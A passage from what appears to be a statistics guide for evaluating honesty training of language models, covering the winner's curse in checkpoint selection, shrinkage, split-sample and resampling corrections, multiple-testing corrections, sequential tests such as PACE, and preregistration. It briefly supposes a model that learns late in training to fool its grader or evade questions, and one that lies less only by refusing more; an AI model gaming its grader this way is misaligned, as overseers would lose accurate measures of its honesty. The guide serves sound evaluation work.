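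### The best of several equally honest models

Suppose five rounds produced five equally honest models. The measured lie rate of model $k$ is

$$m_k = p + c + e_k$$

where $p$ is the true rate, $c$ is the error that all five models share because they answered the same questions, and $e_k$ is the error specific to model $k$. In the running example, $c$ is the 1.7 points of typical error from the questions, and $e_k$ the 1.5 points from the answers. An easy set of questions lowers all five scores equally and has no influence on which is lowest. The winner is simply the model with the luckiest answers.

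With only two models, the gap between their errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points and an average size of 1.7. The two errors average zero in the long run, so the luckier model scores about half the gap, or 0.85 points, below its true rate. For $K$ models, the expected overstatement is

$$\sigma_e\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \text{E}\left[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\right]$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the model-specific error and each $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A low lie rate is good, so the team is really picking a minimum, but the curve is symmetric and the same number applies. A common approximation for $\kappa_K$ is $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. It works only for large $K$, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*: for four candidates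 it gives 1.67, and the correct value is 1.03.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this situation with identical candidates and 500 questions. In their set-up the candidate-specific noise works out at 1.9 points, and the formula comes close to what they observed:

| Candidates | $\kappa_K$ | Overstatement in the running example | Formula for the simulation | Simulated by Zhang and colleagues |
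|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points | 4.3 points | 4.0 points |

So in the running example, the best of 5 rounds looks about 1.7 points more honest than it is, and the best of 20 checkpoints looks about 2.8 points more honest. With 150 equal candidates, roughly the number on Chen and colleagues' leaderboard, the overestimate would be about 4 points. The formula also applies when a team scores one unchanged model five times and keeps the best result.

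The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it can still determine which of two methods scores higher. When Zhang and colleagues gave one system 50 candidates and an equally good one 3, the system with 50 had the higher best score in 94% of simulations. A team makes much the same comparison when it tunes its own honesty method for weeks and runs the competing method three times.

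Halving the overstatement takes four times as many questions. The running example is also a mild case, because all its candidates are weak on the same questions. If different recipes leave the model weak on different questions, part of the error from the draw of questions also becomes candidate-specific, which increases $\sigma_e$.

### When some candidates really are better

Now let the candidates' true lie rates vary with a standard deviation of $s$. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma_e^2}$, and the share of their variance that reflects real differences is

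$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The best-scoring candidate leads the average by $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma_e^2}\;\kappa_K$. If both the true rates and the errors follow a normal distribution, a fraction $h^2$ of that lead is real, and the remaining $1-h^2$ is luck. For the best of five candidates with $\sigma_e$ = 1.5 points:

| Spread of true rates, $s$ | Measured lead over the average | Real lead | Overstatement |
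|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.7 points | 0 points | 1.7 points |
| 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 points | 3.9 points | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |

Larger real differences therefore make the winner more trustworthy. They also suggest a correction, called shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average of all candidates:

$$\hat p_k = \bar m + h^2\,(m_k - \bar m)$$

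A team can estimate $h^2$ from its own scores. Suppose five rounds gave lie rates of 25%, 27%, 28%, 29% and 31%. Their average is 28% and their variance is 5. Scoring noise accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of that variance, which leaves 2.75 for real differences, so $h^2$ is 2.75/5 = 0.55. The best round's 3-point lead over the average shrinks to 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 points, so its estimated lie rate is 26.4% instead of 25%.

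Five scores give only a rough estimate of a variance, however, and one terrible round can inflate it. This makes $h^2$ look high and leaves the winner with too much of its lead. Hu and Tang ran into this problem in experiments where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. An outside test of 600 questions gave a good estimate of each rewrite's real effect. Some rewrites were catastrophic, and the normal formula then overrated the winners. Estimates of $h^2$ from a single run with 16 questions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. On average, though, the correction worked well. At 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too large before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the truth after it.

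Many teams also keep a change only if it beats the current model, which biases the measured improvement even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a new recipe raises the true lie rate by 2.1 points, and the paired comparison has a standard error of 2.1 points. The recipe has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the error in its favour averages 1.53 standard errors, or 3.2 points, so the team records an average fall of about 1.1 points and keeps a model that lies more.

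Hu and Tang added this filter to their formula and compared its predictions with 72 changes that their systems accepted in the first round, before any earlier decision had used the test questions. The accepted changes looked 9.1 points better than they were with 16 questions (the formula predicted 9.0), 3.2 points better with 64 (predicted 3.8), and 0.1 points better with 256 (predicted 1.3). Predictions for single tasks could be far less accurate. On one task, the formula predicted 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9. The formula is accurate enough for planning a project but not for correcting a single result.

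### Scoring again and training again

Real differences between checkpoints can come from the seed alone. Suppose five equally good recipes produce checkpoints whose true lie rates vary by 3 points because of the seed, as in the last row of the table above. The best checkpoint leads by 3.9 points. On average, scoring it again reduces that lead by only 0.8 points, which looks like a successful replication, but training the same recipe with a new seed removes the whole lead.

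Published headline scores often come from one run. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to understand implied meanings. In their main table, the model scores 86.5% on LUDWIG, a test of whether an indirect reply means yes or no. The human average is slightly lower, at 86.2%. Over three independent training runs, however, the model averaged 85.1%, slightly below the human average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The headline score is about one standard deviation above the three-run average, so ordinary variation between seeds is enough to explain the difference, even if nobody picked the best run. Picking the best of several runs would widen the gap between the headline score and the average.

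### Retesting the questions a model failed

Regression to the mean also appears when a team selects questions instead of models. To improve honesty, a team might collect the questions on which a model lied, train on similar material and ask the same questions again. In the running example, the untrained model lies on about 120 of the 400 questions, made up of 90 of the 100 tempting ones and 30 of the 300 others. Its lie rate on this set is 100% by construction. If the team asks these 120 questions again without any training, the model will lie on about 90 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 84 of them, so its lie rate will fall to about 70%.

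The other 280 questions move in the opposite direction, from no lies to about 36, and the overall rate stays at 30%. In general, the expected lie rate when the failed questions are asked again is

$$p + \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{p}$$

which is 0.3 + 0.12/0.3 = 0.7 here. If every question carried the same risk, the variance would be zero and the rate would drop all the way to 30%. If the model always lied on some questions and never on others, it would stay at 100%. Choosing only questions on which the model lied twice in a row reduces the problem without removing it, since the rate would still fall to 87%.

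*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives an example in the opposite direction, from success to failure. The researchers wanted to know whether guidance from a large model, Claude Opus, would make the smaller Claude Haiku fail problems it could already solve. They chose problems that Haiku, Opus and a third model had all answered correctly. When Haiku tried these problems again without guidance, it missed 59% of those from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 83% of those from HLE, an expert-level exam. Without this control, the researchers could easily have blamed the guidance for failures that would have happened anyway.

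An honesty project needs the same control. Suppose the team trains on the 120 failures and the lie rate on them falls from 100% to 50%. The untrained model, asked again at the same settings and graded in the same way, lies on 70%. So 30 points of the fall come from how the team chose the questions, and 20 come from training. The control takes 120 extra answers and has a standard error of 2.7 points, which the team can lower by asking each question several times. The 20 points are a real effect on these questions, but the model may have memorised them, so the team needs to test it on other questions to find out whether it has become more honest.

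Retesting the untrained model fails as a control if the model always gives its most likely answer, because it would repeat every lie and the number of lies would not fall. Yet almost any further training changes some borderline answers, and in a set made up entirely of lies, every change counts as an improvement. A better control in that case is a copy of the model trained for just as long on unrelated material.

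The same thing happens when a team picks a model with a bad baseline because it has more room for improvement. If the team tests ten equally honest models on the 400 questions and picks the worst, that model's measured lie rate will be about 2.3 points too high. Even a training method that does nothing will then seem to lower the rate by about 2.3 points. The team can easily avoid this by scoring the model again after choosing it and using only the new score as the baseline.

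### The best checkpoint of a training run

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured how much of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead remained on new questions. The study used 75 completed training runs on mathematics and common-sense tasks, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run saved between 10 and 31 checkpoints, and the best and worst typically differed in accuracy by 3.5 points.

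To test this, Chang and colleagues randomly split each task's test questions in half 200 times. For each split, they picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for picking. Almost all of this gain was luck, because on the other half the chosen checkpoint was ahead by only 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34.

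Another of their results is consistent with this explanation. When they used all the questions both to pick the best checkpoint and to score it, it led the final one by 0.97 points. Halving the number of questions increased the apparent lead by a factor of 1.37, close to the √2 expected if the lead came from chance alone. The models always gave their most likely answers, so the chance variation came from which questions happened to suit which checkpoint.

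The simplest remedy is for the team to decide before training which checkpoint it will keep, usually the last one, and report its score whatever it is. This removes the bias because the team no longer selects a checkpoint by its score. The team gives up any real improvement a good choice would have brought, but in these experiments that improvement was too small to detect. When Chang and colleagues chose mathematics checkpoints by accuracy on about 300 separate validation questions, the result was only 0.01 points better than the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. With 1,024 validation questions on common-sense tasks, the gain was 0.09 points, also indistinguishable from zero. Checkpoints chosen by validation loss, a measure of how well the model predicts the reference answers, scored about 0.8 points lower than the final checkpoint.

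None of these runs trained for honesty, and the fixed rule could do more harm in honesty training. If a model learns late in training to fool the grader or evade questions, its best checkpoint may be from halfway through. A team worried about this can still choose its rule in advance, such as keeping the last checkpoint whose share of evasive answers is below some limit.

### Selecting on one half and confirming on the other

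A team that wants to pick a winner can do so on one half of its questions and report the winner's score on the other half, as Chang and colleagues did. The reported score is then free of the winner's curse, because the errors that made the model win don't affect it.

Splitting the 400 questions into one half for choosing a round and another for reporting its lie rate makes both steps less precise. With 200 questions per half, the standard error of the reported lie rate rises from 2.3 to 3.2 points. Candidate-specific noise rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points, which makes the choice less reliable. If the true rates of five candidates vary by 1.5 points, the winner's real lead over the average drops from 1.2 points to 1.0. The second half also remains independent of the choice only if the team keeps the winner regardless of its score there. If the winner scores badly and the team switches to the runner-up,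 it has used both halves for selection.

Splitting the questions gives a less inflated score, but it may not lead to a better model. Hu and Tang tested splitting as a rule for accepting changes. Their system picked the best rewrite on one half of the questions and kept it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. Over 32 pairs of runs, the final models were 1.6 points less accurate than those from runs that kept any rewrite that looked better. The standard error was 1.2 points, so the rule may do no harm, but it clearly did not help much. These runs had only 16 selection questions, eight per half, and the rule might work better with several hundred.

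Hu and Tang's more useful result comes from loops that reused one selection set for many rounds. They scored the starting version and the current one on 64 separate questions not used for selection. This took 128 answers, a tenth of the number the loop had already used to score candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as a typical gain, so 64 questions are enough to expose a badly exaggerated result but not to measure a modest one. Shrinkage needed no extra questions and also removed most of the average bias in these loops, but it left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points on individual tasks. Shrinkage compares candidates with one another, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

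### Correcting the winner's score by resampling

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the winner's curse from the scores a team already has. In the running example, their method would draw 219 questions at random, with replacement, from the 400 and find the model that scores best on that draw. It would then compare that model's score on the draw with its score on all 400 questions. The average difference over thousands of draws shows how much luck typically raises the winning score. Multiplying this average by √(219/400) adjusts for the smaller draws, and the team subtracts the result from the reported score. The draws have to be smaller than the full test because the scores on all 400 questions already contain chance gaps between nearly tied models. With a smaller draw, the new noise is much larger than those gaps, so the method doesn't treat them as real differences.

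The correction removed most of the bias when Xu and colleagues tested it on 14 benchmarks. They picked the top model on half of the questions and rescored it on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point reduction is larger than 7 of the 13 improvements that set new records on that benchmark in 2025. The largest correction, 3.9 points, was on a benchmark with 50 questions.

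Unlike splitting, this method uses every question for both choosing and reporting. Xu and colleagues warn that it can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise, as is common for successive rounds of one project. They also assume a fixed set of candidates. If the recipe for round 6 depends on the scores from rounds 1 to 5, this adds a further bias that resampling does not capture, so the corrected score will probably still be too good.

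### SIREN's repeated splitting

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to soften the cost of splitting, which they call SIREN. It works as follows:

1. The team finishes all tuning on one set of questions and freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. It takes a separate pool of questions and splits it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. It scores every candidate on the scoring half and turns the scores $s_k$ into weights, so that better candidates count for more.
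4. It scores the candidates on the held-out half and takes the weighted average of those scores, $t_k$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

In symbols, with $R$ splits,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k} w_{rk}\,t_{rk}, \qquad w_{rk} = \frac{e^{s_{rk}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{rj}/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. To compute the confidence interval, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each question affected the final result, both directly and through the weights, and then randomly reweight the questions many times. This takes milliseconds because it doesn't require repeating the tuning or the scoring.

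The theory requires a shortlist fixed before anyone sees the pool, questions drawn independently from the population of interest, and a fairly large pool. It also requires smooth weights. If the team takes the top candidate in each split, a tiny change in scores can switch the winner, and the interval doesn't account for this variation. In simulations with two nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals from this approach contained the true value only 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

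Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. For each subject, they tuned prompts for 11 open models with two search methods and four budgets, which gave 176 cases. As a reference, they computed the long-run result of SIREN's weighting rule over 100,000 random splits. The best candidate's score on the whole pool exceeded this reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, whereas SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 109 of the 176 cases, the best candidate's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while SIREN's estimate was correct in 167.

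Most of this advantage comes from the choice of reference. The main experiments set $\tau$ to 1 while scores run from 0 to 1, so the weights barely differ. If two candidates are honest on 70% and 76% of the scoring half, their weights are 48.5% and 51.5%, and SIREN's result is about 73%. That is a fair estimate for someone who picks between the two almost at random, but a team that releases the better candidate wants that candidate's score. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The best candidate's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both got the direction right in 165 of the 176 cases. The winner's curse was evidently small here, probably because the pools were large and each shortlist had at most ten candidates.

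For an honesty project, having a separate pool matters more than the choice of $\tau$. The questions that guided ten rounds of training cannot serve as SIREN's pool, because their scores already shaped the shortlist. A team with enough fresh questions can choose its winner on the old ones and score it once on the new ones, which gives an unbiased result for the model it plans to release. SIREN is more useful when several candidates remain and the team wants to use the fresh questions both to compare them and to report a score. The team would then need a much smaller $\tau$, perhaps 0.01, to bring the weighted average close to the winner's score. At that setting, the weights are so sensitive to small differences that the intervals may again be too narrow near ties.

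## Testing many checkpoints, benchmarks and subsets at once

Honesty projects usually compare many scores. A team may test several checkpoints on several benchmarks, break the results down by type of question, and find that one of these scores improved significantly. By convention, a change is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the model had not changed.

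One such test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the expected number of false alarms is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Statisticians call a set of tests that belong together a family. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in the family.

### How many tests a project has really made

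Suppose a team compares five checkpoints with the starting model on three benchmarks, each split into four question categories, and measures both lies and evasive answers. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 120 comparisons, of which about six will be significant at the 5% level even if training did nothing. A team that scans the table and formally tests only the most striking number has in effect made all 120 comparisons.

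The correction therefore has to count every comparison the team could have reported. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons but corrects only for the five it publishes, the chance of a false alarm is still up to 18%. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) avoids this problem when comparing eight systems. Its table for each benchmark shows only the seven comparisons with the base model, but the correction covers all 28 possible pairs. This makes the test stricter, but the number of comparisons corrected for doesn't depend on which systems do best.

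The comparisons in an honesty project also overlap, because they all use the same answers from the starting model. If that model told unusually many lies when the team scored it, every later round will look better. In the running example, the paired difference between two equally honest models has a variance of 0.18 per question. Half of that comes from the starting model's answers, so the differences for any two rounds have a correlation of 0.5. With five rounds and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%, compared with 23% for independent tests. With ten rounds, it is 29% instead of 40%.

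False alarms are therefore rarer than for independent tests, but they tend to come in groups. Three significant rounds in a row may reflect one unlucky scoring of the starting model. Neighbouring checkpoints in a continuing design are even more alike, because they share most of their training and often answer the same question the same way. *Signal and Noise* (2025) assumes that the scores of successive checkpoints are independent when it uses their spread to estimate a benchmark's noise. A team that assumed this when testing for improvement would overrate the evidence from a run of similar results.

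### Three corrections on the same p-values

Suppose a team compares a trained model with the starting model on six categories of question, using different questions for each category. Five of the six p-values are below 0.05. The table gives the threshold for each p-value under three common corrections, and whether it counts as significant.

| Category | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
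|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company figures | 0.003 | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes |
| Health | 0.009 | 0.0083, no | 0.0100, yes | 0.0167, yes |
| Politics | 0.026 | 0.0083, no | 0.0125, no | 0.0250, yes |
| Law | 0.031 | 0.0083, no | 0.0167, no | 0.0333, yes |
| History | 0.045 | 0.0083, no | 0.0250, no | 0.0417, no |
| Sport | 0.400 | 0.0083, no | 0.0500, no | 0.0500, no |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, here six. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances of a false alarm, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related.

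Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and uses Bonferroni's threshold, 0.05/6. If that result passes, the team tests the next smallest at 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Politics fails at 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so law and everything below it fail too. The thresholds can loosen because, if the first result is a real change, only five tests could still produce a false alarm. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer changes, as *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) notes. Bonferroni's main advantage is that it is simpler.

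The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results that the team declares significant. With $m$ tests sorted from the smallest p-value to the largest, the team finds the last position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and accepts that result and all those above it. Law is the last to meet its threshold. Politics narrowly misses its own but still counts, because it lies above law in the list. The guarantee holds for tests that are independent or positively related.

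Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 studies, each with 20 independent outcomes, three of which had really changed. A single test would have detected each real change 81% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of any false alarm | Share of false discoveries | Real changes found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58% | 22% | 2.43 |
| Bonferroni | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.27 |
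| Holm | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.29 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 10.9% | 4.2% | 1.54 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.02 |

The last method controls the false discovery rate under any kind of dependence but finds the fewest real changes. Every correction here missed about half of the real changes or more, and a team can detect them only by using more questions. When nothing had changed, Benjamini-Hochberg produced a false alarm in 4.8% of studies, much like Bonferroni, because every discovery is false in that case.

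The choice of multiple-testing correction can change a paper's conclusions. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmarks across 16 models. Recovery, one of its new measures, correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks, both without correction and with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. With the Holm correction, it did not correlate significantly with any of the six.

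Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false alarm would spoil the claim, as in a final report that training reduced lying on health questions. It is too strict for deciding which categories to investigate next, since a follow-up test can easily catch a false lead. The false discovery rate is better suited to this screening, but it is an average over the whole list, so controlling it at 5% doesn't give each discovery a 95% chance of being real. The weakest discoveries are more doubtful than the strongest. Categories that survive any of these corrections will also tend to look more improved than they are, for the same reason that a winning round does.

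### Comparing several rounds with one baseline

Bonferroni and Holm are also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. If five checkpoints gave identical answers, there would be only one real test, but both methods would still start by dividing 0.05 by five. *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (Dunnett, 1955) introduced a method that accounts for the overlap from a shared baseline. At least one false alarm occurs exactly when the largest test statistic crosses the threshold, so the method sets the threshold from that statistic's distribution.

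For five rounds and a large test, Dunnett's table gives a two-sided threshold of 2.55 standard errors, which an approximation makes slightly too high; the exact value is 2.51. The Bonferroni threshold is 2.58, and the threshold for a single test is 1.96. With the running example's standard error of 2.1 points, a round has to differ from the starting model by 5.3 points under Dunnett's method, 5.5 under Bonferroni and 4.2 without correction. Dunnett's threshold is only slightly lower than Bonferroni's because a correlation of 0.5 is only moderate.

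It helps more to follow Dunnett's advice and give the baseline about $\sqrt{K}$ times as many observations as each of the $K$ other groups, because every comparison uses the baseline. For five rounds, that means scoring the starting model about twice as often as each trained one. With two answers per question from the starting model and one from each later model, the standard error in the running example falls from 2.1 to 1.8 points.

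The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* describes chemistry students who added one more compound to their analysis and found that an earlier result was no longer significant. The extra comparison had raised the threshold for significance, although the earlier compound's effect had not changed. In the guide's example, a result of 2.1 standard errors has a one-sided p-value of 0.02 when it is the only comparison, 0.08 when it is one of five and 0.12 when it is one of ten. An honesty team could make a result look significant by leaving failed rounds out of the analysis, so it should decide which rounds to compare before seeing their scores.

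When the correlations are unknown, the team can estimate the threshold with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test questions:

1. Compute the paired difference $\bar d_k$ between each round $k$ and the starting model, with its standard error.
2. Draw 400 questions at random with replacement from the 400 in the test. Keep every model's answers to a drawn question together.
3. Recompute the paired differences, written $\bar d_k^*$, and find the largest shift:

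$$M^* = \max_k \frac{|\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k|}{\text{SE}_k}$$

4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the largest shifts exceed.

Keeping the answers together preserves the correlation between rounds. If the five differences have a correlation of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 2.3. The correlation might be that high when the later checkpoints are much more like each other than like the starting model. If the test contains several variants of each scenario, the team should draw whole scenarios.

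SIREN uses a similar bootstrap. The bootstrap applies the same random question weights to every system and uses the largest deviation across them. Its guarantee covers only comparisons chosen in advance. Neither bootstrap accounts for seed variation.

### Stopping when the result becomes significant

Many teams test each new round as it finishes and stop at the first significant improvement. If ten rounds in the running example change nothing, a team that does this has about a 14% chance of finding a false improvement, compared with 2.5% for a two-sided test of one round.

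The same problem arises when a team gets a borderline result, adds questions or seeds, and tests again. Patra and Jha simulated trials with no real effect, checking the data after every 10 participants per group, up to 1,000, and stopping as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. By the tenth check, 19.5% of the trials had shown a false effect, and by the end 37.6% had. Hu and Tang added four seeds to one of their experiments after seeing the results of the first four. They reported the two batches separately and called the combined p-values exploratory.

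One remedy, alpha spending, divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate among the planned looks before the first one. In an example from Patra and Jha, researchers who plan one look halfway through and one at the end can use thresholds of about 0.005 and 0.048. These add up to slightly more than 0.05 because both looks include the first half of the data. The 5% limit no longer holds if the researchers add looks they didn't plan for.

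A team that doesn't know how many rounds it will run can spend alpha by halving the threshold each time, testing round 1 at 0.025, round 2 at 0.0125 and so on. The thresholds always add up to less than 0.05. But the threshold for round 10 is about 0.00005, and in the running example only a fall of 9 or 10 points would pass. Shawn (2026) argues in *PACE* that fixed corrections require knowing the number of tests in advance and miss real gains. The halving rule removes the need to know the number of tests, but it can still miss real gains.

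### PACE and tests that allow any stopping time

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the team looks and whenever it stops. PACE applies one to AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and must decide whether to keep each change. Translated to honesty training, it works like a betting game. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the questions one by one, skipping those on which both models are honest or both lie. On each remaining question, it bets half its current wealth that the new model is the honest one:

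$$E \leftarrow E\,\bigl(1 + 0.5\,(2w-1)\bigr)$$

$E$ is the wealth, and $w$ is 1 if the new model was honest and the old one lied, and 0 if it was the other way round. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The team accepts the new model as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the questions run out first, it keeps the old one. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, but with one loss, the new model needs ten wins.

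If the new model is no better, each bet is fair at best, so the average wealth can't exceed 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds whenever the team stops, so stopping early doesn't raise the error rate.

Shawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, using 40 questions to decide whether to accept each change and 120 fresh questions to check those decisions. When no real improvement was available, agents that kept every higher-scoring change accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on the fresh questions. Agents using PACE accepted an average of 0.3 or fewer per run. When the experiment included one large real improvement, PACE accepted only that change. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well there,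 so the large improvement over the usual practice came from using a statistical test rather than from PACE's betting method.

The real improvements in these experiments were also very large, at 57 and 74 percentage points for the two models tested. PACE is much weaker on changes of the size common in honesty training. In the running example, the fall from 30% to 24% produces about 58 wins and 34 losses. An ordinary one-sided paired test at the 5% level would detect this about 80% of the time, and PACE only about half the time. With a bet of half the wealth, more questions may not help detect a marginal gain, though Shawn writes that such a gain needs many questions. The wealth tends to shrink as the test goes on if the new model wins fewer than 63% of the bets. A bet of a quarter would raise the detection rate in the example to about 65%. Patra and Jha found a similar loss of power with a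 different anytime-valid test. By 400 participants per group, it had detected a small effect in 48% of trials, compared with about 81% for a test planned for that size.

PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time. A project that tests 20 useless candidates can expect up to one false acceptance, as Shawn acknowledges. Hu and Tang point out two further ways to lose the guarantee:

- Choosing the best candidate first. If a team scores four candidates and runs PACE on the winner with the same questions, the lucky wins that got it chosen count again as evidence. The bets are no longer fair, and the chance of a false acceptance can rise to nearly 20%. The team can test the winner on fresh questions instead, or raise the required wealth from 20 to 80.
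- Reusing questions across rounds. If earlier results on these questions influenced the new recipe, the new model may win on them without being more honest in general. Shawn treats this as something to check by experiment, and the proof doesn't cover it.

A strict test can also slow a project down. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions, requiring a significant result on a paired test before accepting a change left two models 7.4 and 12.3 points less accurate on a classification task than keeping every apparent improvement. With 64 questions, the gap was still about 4 and 6 points. Their preregistered runs also did not reproduce the loss of accuracy that Shawn saw when agents kept accepting useless changes. It therefore seems reasonable to accept promising but unproven recipes during development, especially in a restart design, where a useless one does little lasting harm. The claim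 that training reduced lying still needs a proper test at the end.

### Naming one primary measure in advance

A team can avoid most corrections by deciding in advance which comparison will settle the question. For example, it could compare the final model with the starting model on the overall lie rate of the sealed set. This is one test, so it can use the full 5% significance level. In the running example, a change of 4.2 points would be significant, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would raise the threshold to 6.4 points.

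Preregistration means publicly recording such a plan before collecting the data. Patra and Jha cite a study of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis. The figure was 44% for registered reports, which journals accept based on the plan, before the results exist. The two groups may have tested different kinds of ideas, but a gap this large suggests that ordinary papers leave out many failed tests.

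Researchers can't plan every round of a multi-round project in advance, but they can write down the final analysis before opening the sealed set. The plan should specify the measure, models, number of questions and seeds, and any corrections. Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan before their main experiment and applied Holm's method within each group of tests. Several hypotheses failed, including one based on a loss of accuracy in their earlier runs. They also listed their departures from the plan, such as finishing the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 were complete.

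A single primary measure can miss unexpected harm. If the lie rate is the only measure tested, a model that lies less because it refuses more often would look like a success. Measuring the share of openly honest answers avoids that problem, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become less accurate or had started refusing harmless requests.

One solution is to keep other measures in a separate, secondary group. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which compares AI models, applies Holm's method to the ten comparisons in its primary family and reports its secondary analyses separately. Harms need different treatment because correcting for many tests makes every change harder to detect, and missing a rise in refusals may be worse than a false alarm. For harms, a team should report uncorrected results and follow up anything suspicious on fresh questions.

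A non-significant rise in refusals doesn't show that refusals stayed the same. To claim that they did, the team must set the largest rise it would accept and show that the data rule out anything bigger. Suppose the limit is 3 points, and the measured rise is 1 point with a standard error of 1.5. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1 + 1.645 × 1.5 = 3.5 points, so the model fails the check even though the rise is far from significant. If the team claims success only when the lie rate has fallen and every such check passes, it needs no correction for the extra tests, because adding a condition can't make a false claim of success more likely.

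## How repeated use of one benchmark misleads later rounds

Corrections for multiple testing start from a list of comparisons. A multi-round project has no such list in advance, because the team designs each recipe after seeing how the earlier ones scored. If round 3 had gone badly, round 4 would have produced a different model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that standard statistical theory assumes the analyst chooses all tests before seeing the data. Their paper founded adaptive data analysis, the study of what happens when that assumption fails.

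Suppose a team learns only whether each round beat the best one so far, and uses that result to choose its next recipe. The second recipe can take two forms, the third can take four, and the tenth can take 512. The team trains ten models but could have trained any of 1,023, and a Bonferroni correction would have to cover all 1,023. If the team sees the exact number of lies out of 400, the tenth recipe alone has more than 10²³ possible versions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this dependence on earlier scores as a separate problem from false discovery.

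### From log *k* to *k*

For $k$ models fixed before anyone sees the questions, the worst error is easy to bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one measured rate misses the true rate by more than $\varepsilon$. Adding up these chances, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, do, gives

$$\Pr(\text{any error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$. With 400 questions, that is 8.7 points for 10 models and 11.5 points for 1,000. The error grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so testing 100 times as many models adds less than 3 points.

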